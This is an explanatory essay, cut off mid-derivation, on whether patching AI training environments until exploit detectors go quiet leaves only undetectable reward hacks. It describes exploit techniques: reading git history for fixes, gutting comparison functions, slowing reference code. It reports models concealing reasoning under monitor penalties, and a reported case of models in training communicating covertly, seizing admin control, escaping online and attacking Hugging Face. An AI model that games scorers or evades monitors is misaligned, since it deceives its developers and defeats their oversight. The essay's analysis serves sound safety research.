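# Does repairing training environments until the detectors go quiet leave only the exploits they cannot see?

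## How environments are repaired against detectors, and what the worry claims

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models that write code or operate software train in environments. An environment consists of a task, its tools (typically a command line in an isolated container), and an automatic scorer, such as a test suite that the submitted code must pass. The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the actions. One training step of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model series from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses about 25,000 attempts. People cannot read that many, so the automatic score has to substitute for human judgement that the work was done.

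An exploit is a way to score well in an environment without doing the intended task, and using one is called reward hacking. Developers search for exploits with automated detectors, repair those they find, and repeat until the detectors find no more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people about training environments, and they consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a mark of quality that takes "extensive iteration" to reach. The dispute is over whether this process leaves an environment with few exploits or one whose remaining exploits are those the detectors cannot find.

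### How an exploit earns reward

In group-relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the policy attempts the same task several times (sixteen for MiMo-V2.6). Leaving refinements aside, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward. The update makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of sixteen attempts pass, each pass gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and a pass by exploit gets the same advantage as a pass by solving the task. On a task that the policy cannot yet solve, an exploit that is the only pass among sixteen attempts gets even more, about +0.94.

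Coding environments built from the history of public software are one example. The builder picks a bug that the maintainers have already fixed and puts the code from before the fix into a container. The policy gets the bug report, and the scorer runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. But the container may also hold the project's later history, including the fix, because Git, the usual version-control system, stores every recorded change. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a task on Django, a Python web framework, in which the model ran `git show`, read the maintainers' fix, edited the same function and checked the result, instead of finding the fault from the bug report. That task came from the benchmark SWE-bench, but *Maco-RL* also reports models retrieving ready-made solutions during training.

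*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that containers leaked later commits (recorded changes) first in SWE-bench and then again in its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. That figure rests on a model's judgement, but *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) adds supporting evidence that the score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the Git history and the web.

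Whether a model used an exploit does not depend only on whether it broke an explicit rule. A November 2025 note on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the evaluator's intent as the criterion. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) defines an exploit more narrowly, as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. That definition would miss the Django copy, because a copied fix behaves just like the original and can be identified only from a record of how the model produced it.

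### Three kinds of detector

A static check inspects an environment's files and code, and needs no policy. For the Django task, it would list every commit later than the task's starting point. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), who audited 147 training environments, describe a similar fault in SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. The builders had inserted each bug as an uncommitted edit, so one Git command displayed the bug and another undid it. A simple companion check feeds the scorer worthless submissions, such as an empty file or a constant answer, to confirm that they score about zero. All such checks can find only faults that somebody has thought of beforehand. Zarov and colleagues found many classes of fault in transcripts before they found them in code.

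A monitor reads those transcripts, which include the commands, their output, and often the model's written reasoning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, tabulates the traces that shortcuts leave. A model that mines the repository's history runs `git log` or looks up a tag, one that fetches a fix from outside searches the web for the bug report's exact title, and one that tampers with the scorer edits the test configuration. Shortcuts can also show up in the scores. In an environment that asked for a WebAssembly interpreter, Zarov and colleagues noticed that 53 of 225 sessions had ended at exactly 28.74 points, the score a program earned by printing "error" for every input.

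A monitor can only report exploits that some policy has already tried, and it also raises false alarms. In one transcript in *Coding or Cheating?*, a model recalls that the FFmpeg project had fixed the bug, searches every branch for the fix, finds nothing, and then works from the code. A filter on `git log` would flag that session, although the model copied no fix.

The third kind of detector is a hack agent, a model told to look for exploits in an environment before training begins. It shows whether an attack earned a full score. A full score doesn't always mean the agent found an exploit, because hack agents sometimes solve the task as intended. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 4,848 attacks that passed, and a judge model classed only 75% of them as hacks.

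A hack agent can miss a large exploit. KernelBench scores programs for graphics processors partly on speed, measured as the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. On one of its tasks, a hack agent that could read the scorer's code slowed the reference program down, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues also ran 49 attacks on that task without access to the code, and none found this exploit. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real exploits that it reports. Nobody can compute it directly for a real environment, because that would require a complete list of the exploits.

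### One turn of the loop

A patch is a change to the environment or its scorer that closes an exploit, and the patching loop is detection, patching and renewed detection until the detectors report nothing. The version that Zhong and colleagues built runs with three models and goes like this:

1. A hack agent attacks the task, with up to three attempts. Later attempts start from the transcripts of the failed ones.
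2. If an attack succeeds, a fixer model reads the transcript and the scorer's code and edits the scorer so that the attack no longer pays. It can also rule that the attack was an honest solution and leave the scorer alone.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the patch comes out again and the fixer gets the record of the failure.
4. The hack agent attacks the patched version.

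Other developers carry out the same steps differently. Zarov and colleagues relied on monitors to audit 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days during training, and merged 305 fixes.

Step 3 includes an honest solver because an environment that rejects every submission has no exploits. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effect by running a later version of the loop with and without its validation checks. Removing the checks lowered the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5, when it could see the scorer's code, from 63.1% to 57.5%, but also lowered the pass rate of the model's honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. A model's judgment that a repair works is no substitute for these checks. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the correct fix, and that only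 one of the seven exploitable tasks a judge model reported as repaired had been repaired.

Patches also vary in how much they close. One environment in *Avalon-M1* required agents to write a C compiler, and its scorer re-tested each submission on altered copies of the public test programs to catch memorised answers. The alterations only renamed variables and changed spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored variable names and spacing, matched all 518 altered programs, and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper rewrites of the programs raised the table's miss rate from zero to 98.6%.

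Zeng and colleagues describe how the loop progressed on one task, involving the astronomy library Astropy. The scorer accepted the policy's whole working directory, so a submission could include its own tests. The fixer restricted the transfer to one source file and added tests of its own. The next attack replaced the library function that compares results with one that does nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but an attack reached into the calling code and overwrote that function, so the fixer moved the checks inline. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests or exited early, and the fixer made a repair after each. All three of Claude Opus 5's attacks on the final version failed, even though it could see the scorer's code.

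The loop needs a stopping rule. In Zhong and colleagues' version, it stops after three failed attacks, and the task then counts as "robust against the current hacker". This result covers only that hacker, which can also miss an exploit by chance. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of finding a given exploit, all three miss it with probability $(1-p)^3$, which is 73% for $p = 0.1$. Attempts that learn from earlier failures should do somewhat better. Loops also stop when they reach an iteration limit, in which case the hack agent may still have been succeeding. A detector is quiet when it reports no exploits, or fewer than a set threshold. Xiaomi, for example, repeated its cleanup until its hack agent found nothing in any environment.

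### Goodhart's law: the measure and the target

The worry about quiet detectors is an application of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The later and better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

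The law applies to two optimisers here. In training, the policy pushes up the score, which is used to measure whether it did the task. In the patching loop, the developer or the fixer model pushes down the number of exploits that the detectors report, which is used to measure how sound the environment is. The loop's target is zero reports, although the goal is zero exploits.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional mechanism, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the measure also selects for the difference between them. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who are not always good. Similarly, a developer who patches environments in response to detector reports gets environments whose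 faults go unreported. In the extremal mechanism, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extreme, so a fall from forty reports to twenty might mean a good deal, while a fall from one to none might mean very little. In the causal mechanism, changing the measure does not affect the goal, as when a patch disables `git show` but leaves the later commits in place. The adversarial mechanism requires someone who games the measure. Nobody in the repair loop has a stake in fooling the detectors before training starts, so this mechanism can operate only once there is a policy that gains by evading them.

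### Three claims that need different evidence

The share claim is that patching raises the proportion of undetected exploits among those that remain. Suppose an environment has ten exploits and detectors report eight. If the developer closes those eight and introduces no new ones, the undetected share rises from a fifth to all of the remaining exploits, even though the environment has eight fewer exploits. Testing the claim requires an independent count of exploits before and after patching, sorted by whether the loop's own detectors report each one. It would be surprising if the claim were false, but it can be true even when patching greatly improves the environment.

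The number claim is that patching leaves more undetected exploits than before, or makes the policy use them more. Removing detected exploits cannot do that by itself. One possible cause is that the patch's new code introduces new faults. For example, after the Astropy fixer added a comparison function, the hack agent attacked that function next. Another possible cause is displacement, in which the policy switches to a different exploit when one is blocked. After Zarov and colleagues removed later commits from the repositories in the OpenSWE collection, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. But the auditors saw these fetches, so they documented a move to another detectable exploit. A move to an undetectable one would have looked to them like honest progress. To support the number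 claim, researchers would have to train copies of the same policy in patched and unpatched environments and find, by some outside method, more hacking of the kinds the detectors don't report in the patched ones.

The reading claim concerns the evidence rather than the environment. Once developers have patched against a detector, they can no longer use its silence to judge how sound the environment is. Part of this holds even without patching, because the result depends on the attacker as well as the tests. When Rajan ran the same 49 tasks past two attackers, 22.4% of the tasks turned out to be exploitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

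Patching can widen the gap between attack success rates measured with and without access to the scorer's code. In Zeng and colleagues' loop on the benchmark Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it attacked without the code or other hints. When it could see the code, the rate fell from 99.3% to 63.1%. Both declines are real improvements, but someone who had only the 12.1% figure would badly underestimate how exploitable the benchmark remained.

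The most direct test of the reading claim would use a method independent of the detectors to compare environments where the detectors found nothing on first inspection with environments where they found nothing only after patching. If the patched group had more exploits, the same clean reading would be weaker evidence that a patched environment is free of them. Careless construction might explain part of the difference, which matters for identifying the cause but not for a developer who has only the reading to go on.

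### Patching is not penalising

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from penalising exploits rather than patching the environment. Penalising leaves the environment unchanged and cuts the policy's reward whenever a detector, usually a monitor, flags an attempt.

Penalising a detected exploit and patching the environment affect the policy differently. Suppose again that fourteen of sixteen attempts fail and the other two use the same exploit, one openly and one in a form the monitor misses. Penalising sets the open attempt's reward to zero. The missed attempt then has an advantage of +0.94 and the open one −0.06, so the update strengthens whatever distinguished them, such as a different command or less candid reasoning. A patch that closes the exploit gives both attempts zero reward. All sixteen then tie, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group about hiding.

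In some experiments, penalising hacking led models to conceal it. Rogero cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which using a monitor of a model's written reasoning as part of the training signal could lead the model to obscure that reasoning and keep hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, cites the same work as evidence that reward hacking can become harder to spot, so the two citations count as one piece of evidence. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions, reports more mixed results. Penalties reduced hacking more than screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update, but in some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

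None of this transfers directly to a repair loop that finishes before training. In that loop, the policy earns no reward for evading a detector, and any selection acts on which exploits remain available. This difference weakens when developers patch during training based on transcript audits, because by then the policy has been rewarded for the exploits the monitors missed. Some developers also combine patching before training with detection during it. Xiaomi patched its environments beforehand and had a grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero during training, so a low rate of detected hacking in that run cannot be attributed to patching alone.

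## The case that patching selects for undetected exploits

A scorer has no exploits only if it rejects every unacceptable way of earning the score, including the ways nobody has thought of. Patching blocks exploits one at a time, while the policy produces new attempts for as long as training continues. Tasks are also getting longer and using more tools, which opens more routes to the score, and stronger models are better at finding those routes. On this view, exploits never run out. Patching ends when the detectors can find no more, and the exploits they cannot detect stay in the environment.

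The premise has some mathematical support. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designer wants as a test suite stands in for working software. The theorem shows that, for any environment and any true reward, only a trivial proxy, such as one that scores everything alike, can be guaranteed to be unhackable.

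Hacking could still be rare without such a guarantee. To estimate how common it is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their geometric analysis implies that such a fall is more likely with stronger optimisation and less likely with a proxy closer to the true reward. Closing a real exploit therefore makes a fall less likely, but a stronger policy makes it more likely, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

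Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues from observed behaviour: "When one avenue for cheating is closed, AI agents often escalate." Agents that can't find leaked answers on the web go to GitHub for the test's source code. If developers restrict GitHub, as the Qwen team did, the agents look for workarounds, and then for copies on other sites. In at least one case they resorted to cyberattacks. However, these steps come from different companies' models on different tests, so they don't show how a single policy responds as its ways of cheating are closed off.

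One of Rogero's cases follows a single system before and after a patch. For over two months, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

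This is good evidence that closing one route does not necessarily stop a policy that is still being rewarded for finding others. It is weaker evidence about quiet detectors, because the fault lay in the infrastructure around the environments and OpenAI had not repeatedly patched against a detector until it went quiet. There is also no comparison run to show whether the models would have broken out anyway.

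Rogero also concedes that sources generally agree that hardening reduces reward hacking, and that results are mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, found less hacking in the more capable models. But this result measures how often models choose to hack, and a model that seldom hacks could still be better at finding exploits once training rewards hacking.

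Patching could select for undetected exploits through three mechanisms, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others. In survivorship, patching removes the exploits that detectors find and leaves the ones they miss. In displacement, the policy moves from a patched exploit to something else that still earns reward. In repair aimed at the detector, the developer keeps a patch because the detector stopped flagging the exploit, whether or not the exploit is gone.

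### Survivorship

Suppose each round of detection finds a given exploit with probability $d$, independently of earlier rounds, and the developer then closes it for good. The exploit survives $k$ rounds with probability $(1-d)^k$. Now take an environment with 80 easy exploits ($d = 0.5$) and 20 hard ones ($d = 0.05$), and suppose that the patches introduce no new faults. The expected numbers are:

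| Rounds completed | Easy exploits left | Hard exploits left | Hard share | Finds in the next round | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 41 | 41% |
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 32% | 21 | 36% |
| 2 | 20 | 18.1 | 47% | 10.9 | 29% |
| 3 | 10 | 17.1 | 63% | 5.9 | 22% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 86% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 99% | 0.6 | 5% |

After five rounds, the total number of exploits has fallen from 100 to 18, and the share that are hard to detect has risen from 20% to 86%. The claim that patching increases their share therefore holds. Survivorship alone does not support the claim that patching increases their number, because it can only remove exploits. The number of hard-to-detect exploits also falls, from 20 to 15.5.

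These figures strongly support the reading claim. Over those five rounds, the expected number of exploits found per round falls about twentyfold, from 41 to 2, while the number of exploits present falls less than sixfold. This happens because the detector, though unchanged, is less sensitive to the exploits that remain. Its average sensitivity drops from 41% to 11%, as the last column shows. Two reports would suggest about five exploits in an unpatched environment with the original mix, but about eighteen after five rounds of patching.

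This argument depends on some exploits being easier to find than others. If every exploit had the same $d$, patching would reduce the total without changing the mix, and a report would mean the same after ten rounds as before the first. The more $d$ varies, the more misleading it is when the detectors find nothing. An exploit with $d = 0$, which the detectors cannot find, survives any number of rounds.

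After ten rounds of the example, the chance that an eleventh finds nothing is about 52%, and an environment that passes this way still has about twelve exploits on average. A developer who estimated how many exploits remain from the number found in each round would underestimate them. The first five rounds find roughly 41, 21, 11, 6 and 3 exploits. These numbers nearly halve each time, as they would for a single population of exploits with $d = 0.5$. On that assumption about three would remain after the fifth round, but eighteen actually do.

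Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a simple model of the regressional mechanism. A regulator has a goal $G$ but sees only a metric $M$, which is $G$ plus random noise, and keeps the states in which $M$ exceeds a threshold. For a patching loop, $G$ would be the absence of exploits, $M$ the absence of reports, and the noise would come from what the detectors miss. A developer who discarded every environment with a report would match the model closely. Patching changes environments instead of choosing among them, but the effect is similar.

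Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it may still be the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the example, the developer would divide the two finds by a sensitivity of 11% to get eighteen. But the developer would need to know the detector's sensitivity to the exploits that remain, which its record on the exploits it has already found overstates.

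The problem is also partly extremal, because the relation between reports and actual exploits changes when reports become rare. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that misreads wind speeds above its design limit. As repairs bring the number of reports close to zero, the exploits reported shift from mostly easy to detect to mostly hard to detect, so each report stands for many more exploits that the detectors missed.

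Exploits that survive patching matter more if the policy can find them, and the volume of training makes that more likely. An exploit that a policy hits once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of turning up within 3,000, and Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts in a single training step. Those attempts are spread over many tasks, so the comparison works best for a fault that many environments share. After the first success, reinforcement makes the exploit more common, whereas a hack agent gets three attempts at a task without this reinforcement.

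### Displacement

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes the general pattern. If an agent's criterion ranks $X$ best and the designers add a penalty that covers $X$, the agent may next choose $X'$, the option most like $X$ that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, so similar behaviours may well score highly too.

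Repeated patching during training can select for undetected exploits, because developers close each alternative they see and the policy can settle only on one they don't. The policy's switches from one exploit to another leave the number of exploits unchanged, but they can increase the use of undetected ones. A single switch doesn't favour undetected exploits. If anything, a close relative of a detected exploit should be easier to recognise than an unrelated one, and Zarov and colleagues did see their policy switch from the Git history to GitHub.

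In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this belongs to the adversarial variety, specifically the cobra effect. The name comes from a story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for raising a metric, and the agent raises it through a cause the regulator had overlooked or assumed was fixed. The metric here is the environment's score, whereas in survivorship it was the number of reports. The reward alone is enough to produce this behavior, so the policy needs no prior tendency to deceive.

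The adversarial variety has become more relevant as models have improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not consider it because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough to manipulate the measure, and warned that its results might not hold once models were. Rogero recounts that by June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had included exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

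Before training, the same tendency helps the developer. In the loop that Zhong and colleagues built, each patch pushes the hack agent towards exploits that were "invisible before", which the fixer can then close too. Displacement does harm when nobody patches the new exploits. Once the loop stops, the policy in training is the next model to look for a way round the patches.

Displacement is also incomplete, at least at first. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tasks that require tools, reports that hardening its environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. The most effective single measure, a firmer boundary around the evaluation, cut exploits by 41.5%. If the models had switched to another exploit every time one was closed, the total would hardly have changed. But these models were not in training, so they could not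 learn to get round the changes, and the benchmark counts only the exploits it can detect.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when patching and training run together. Each environment is a set of written regulations, on a subject such as airline tickets or drug patents, with a scoring rubric. The policy writes a plan, and a second model works out the plan's consequences and scores it. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, a model writes a new rule against the loophole, and the rule is added to the policy's next prompt. A plan that breaks any of the added rules earns no reward.

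For 32 of the environments, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that had later closed loopholes, so they knew which loopholes to look for. In 60 attempts per environment, the trained policy rediscovered 61% of them. The same model with the same kind of growing rule list, but without any training, found 43%. Sixty independent attempts with no new rules found 54%. So the added rules broadened the search only when combined with training. This is a reason to be cautious about hack agents, which usually work from prompts. An untrained agent may stop finding exploits in a patched environment where a trained policy would continue to find them.

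The effect depends on the environment having other exploits for the policy to move to. In two further sets of environments, with deliberately planted loopholes, the trained policy led the untrained model with a rule list by only 5.5 and 1.2 percentage points, compared with 18 in the earlier environments. Liu and colleagues attribute the early levelling-off in these two sets to each environment having its loopholes concentrated in one place. If they are right, patching should work best in environments with few distinct faults, and displacement should be worst in large, realistic ones.

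The drug-patent environment shows a sequence of such moves. The first new rule stopped companies from stacking several 30-month delays to a generic competitor's approval, a loophole that the US Congress closed in 2003. The next rules limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust scrutiny in 2013. Later rules dealt with minor reformulations and with "product hopping", for which Congress has so far only considered bills. Liu and colleagues treat this match with the historical order as a tendency, not a rule, and it comes from a single case chosen for close study.

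### Repair aimed at the detector

A loop that keeps patches because they stop the alarm can keep a patch that leaves the exploit in place. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, a form of the causal variety of Goodhart's law, and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching the pupils more. It can happen without anyone intending it. A fixer model that works from the transcript of one attack can block just the command or file used in that attack. The same attack will then fail, but the underlying flaw may remain.

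The risk depends on the test a patch must pass. A judge model's approval is a weak test, since only one of Rajan's seven repairs was real. Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. use a stricter one, requiring the patch to withstand a fresh attack, but a superficial patch can still pass if the hack agent fails to find a variant of the exploit.

Of the three mechanisms, only this one can add to the number of undetected exploits before training begins. In the earlier example of an environment with 100 exploits, the detectors find about 82 over five rounds, and the hard group shrinks by about 4.5. If more than about 5.5% of the repairs (4.5 out of 82) leave the exploit in place but stop it from setting off the detector, the environment ends up with more exploits that the detectors rarely or never report than it had at the start.

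At 10%, about 8 silenced exploits join the 15.5 hard survivors, making 24, up from 20 originally. The expected finds in the next round stay at 2 because the silenced exploits trigger nothing, so the loop's readings don't show the difference. Both the number claim and the reading claim then hold, even though the total number of exploits falls from 100 to 26.

Liu and colleagues make the strongest published claim that patches go wrong in this way. They write that patches by language models, models' criticism of their own plans, and adjustments to training "often close only shallow exploits" and leave the underlying mechanism in place. The most effective training adjustment they report lowered the share of known loopholes rediscovered from 70% to 57% in three environments. When asked to criticize its own plans, the policy flagged 37% of its own loopholes.

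The evidence on patches comes from five environments in which Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 iterations to 100. The policy kept finding loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 per environment. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans kept the structure of the original exploit and adapted to the wording of the new rules. The diagnosis is that many rules restricted the visible way of earning reward but not the mechanism behind it. As a hypothetical example, a rule against booking "hidden-city" tickets, where the passenger gets off at the connection, would leave in place the pricing that makes the longer journey cheaper.

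But the same runs suggest that the patches had some effect. In four of the five environments, the score peaked early and then declined, and on airline tickets the best score came before any rule had been added. In four of the five, no plan passed in the final iteration. If passing means complying with every accumulated rule, which was the condition for earning reward, the policy was by then producing no exploits that earned reward. It may equally have had no legitimate plans left, since there were up to 58 rules and the loop had no non-exploiting solver to check that a legitimate plan could still score.

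Liu and colleagues also say that patching redirects the search towards loopholes that are harder to detect. The 37% figure can't confirm this, because it averages over the loopholes discovered and doesn't compare early ones with late ones. Their patches were sentences in a prompt, each written in response to a single exploit, and a code change that has to survive a fresh attack may well fix more of the underlying flaw. The runs do show that, in at least two of the five environments, a policy in training can satisfy the wording of a patch and keep the exploit. They don't measure how often patches fail like this, and in the example above the number claim depends on whether that rate is above or below about one repair in eighteen.

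## The case that patching is weak selection and removes real faults

The defence of the patching loop starts from the fact that deleting the later commits from a repository removes them for every policy that trains there, whatever prompted the deletion. When Xiaomi prepared environments for *MiMo-V2.6*, it removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution. A hack agent that knew the exploits from earlier experiments then found many routes that Xiaomi had neither observed in training nor covered in the cleanup, and Xiaomi closed those too. The agent may have missed others, but these were real leaks that a policy could have used. In the training run that followed, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, though the penalties during training may account for part of that.

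Patching also arguably exerts much less selection pressure than training. Thirty training steps at MiMo-V2.6's batch size produce about 750,000 scored attempts, and the updates push the policy towards whatever scored well. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes, about two per environment. When repair ends before training begins, the policy also gets no reward for evading the detector. On this view, a developer who patches is using the detector for inspection, which should degrade it much more slowly than training against it.

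### Choosing by a test and training against it

Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) makes this distinction for AI models themselves. In the post's example, a laboratory has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (roughly, one with the goals its developers intended), but 90% of the ideas produce misaligned models. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

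Suppose the laboratory adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott thinks a model that passes the test after this training is probably aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test, because training would only have to make a small change, from detectable to undetectable misalignment. This is a judgement, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. Now suppose the laboratory instead runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another random idea. A model that passes is then aligned 50% of the time, which follows from the set-up.

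MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice asks passers-by without warning, so the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

The same arithmetic works for environments. Suppose that 10% of candidate environments are sound, and that the detector passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Then

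$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=0.5.$$

A candidate passes 18% of the time, so the developer expects to build between five and six for each one that passes. The formula does not include the number of candidates tried, so one that passes on the fortieth try is as likely to be sound as one that passes on the first, if the candidates are independent draws from the same known distribution. MacDermott concludes that Goodhart's law does not apply to this way of optimising.

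Resampling preserves the value of the test, but it can't make a poor test good. MacDermott grants that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the assumption of independence. The same community thinks up all the ideas, so if one fails, the others are probably worse than they looked. For environments, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's method produces sound ones 20% of the time and a 50% chance that it never does, which keeps the average at 10%. A candidate that passes on the first try is still 50% likely to be sound. After five failures, the next one to pass is only 34% likely to be sound, and after ten failures, 19%. The detector's error rates stay the same, but a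 run of failures is evidence that the method never works.

### A patched environment is not a fresh draw

Successive patches of one environment are much more closely related than random resamples would be, because the fixer writes each new candidate from the detector's report on the last one. MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation isn't purely random resampling either, since developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but says it is plausibly still much closer to resampling than to gradient descent.

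Whether that holds for patching depends on what the fixer does with the report. An environment cannot cheat a detector, but a fixer that has to make a particular attack fail knows the test in advance, as Bob's passer-by does. The short step is available too. If an environment failed because an attack ran `git show`, the fixer can block that one command, and the environment will pass with the later commits still in place.

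Take 100 candidate environments with the same numbers as before. On first inspection, 18 pass, of which nine are sound and nine faulty. The detector flags the other 82, of which 81 are faulty and one is a false alarm. Instead of discarding the 82, the developer patches each until it passes. Let $g$ be the share of the 81 faulty environments that patching makes sound, with the rest merely ceasing to trigger the detector, and suppose that patching does no harm to the false alarm. All 100 environments now pass, and the number of sound ones depends on $g$:

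| Share of flagged faulty environments made sound ($g$) | Sound among the 82 patched | Sound among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 14% (one in seven) | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% |

The top row is MacDermott's training case, in which every environment passes and the share of sound ones is no higher than before. Patching does better than discarding when $g$ exceeds about 49%, and it leaves the developer with 100 usable environments instead of 18. In this example, when $g$ is above the same threshold, a quiet detector is stronger evidence of soundness in a patched environment than in one that passed on first inspection, and when $g$ is below it, weaker evidence.

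The reply to MacDermott states the general rule in terms of odds. The odds that something is sound after it passes a test are the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier sound candidates are to pass than faulty ones. Discarding failures leaves the prior odds at 1:9 and multiplies them by nine. Patching until everything passes reduces the multiplier to one, so the repairs alone have to raise the odds from 1:9 to at least 1:1. The reply argues that this trade can be worth making, and that learning from failures is better than only redrawing. A transcript of a working exploit shows the fixer where the fault is, and a developer who discards the environment and builds another at random loses that information. The link between successive patches is therefore also the main reason to expect patching to work.

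Much then depends on $g$, but there is little published evidence about it. Rajan's rate of one real repair in seven would put a developer in the second row of the table, but the sample is very small. Loops that attack each patch again should do better, but Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues report how often attacks succeed, not the share of environments made sound.

The table also makes patching look better than it is, because it assumes each environment has only one fault. An environment with several exploits is sound only once all of them are fixed, and the survivorship example showed that the hard-to-detect ones can remain after many rounds of successful repair.

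### How much selection the loop applies

Suppose a developer asks a fixer for $n$ patches, scores each with the detector and keeps the best. The usual measure of how far this shifts the outcome is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{q}{p}\right],$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities of the different patches before selection and $q$ the probabilities after it. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and zero nats means that selection changed nothing.

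To work it out for the best of $n$, replace each patch's score by its rank $u$, the fraction of the fixer's patches that score no higher. For a randomly drawn patch, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$, which is $\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$. For the highest rank, $\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=-1/n$, and this gives

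$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

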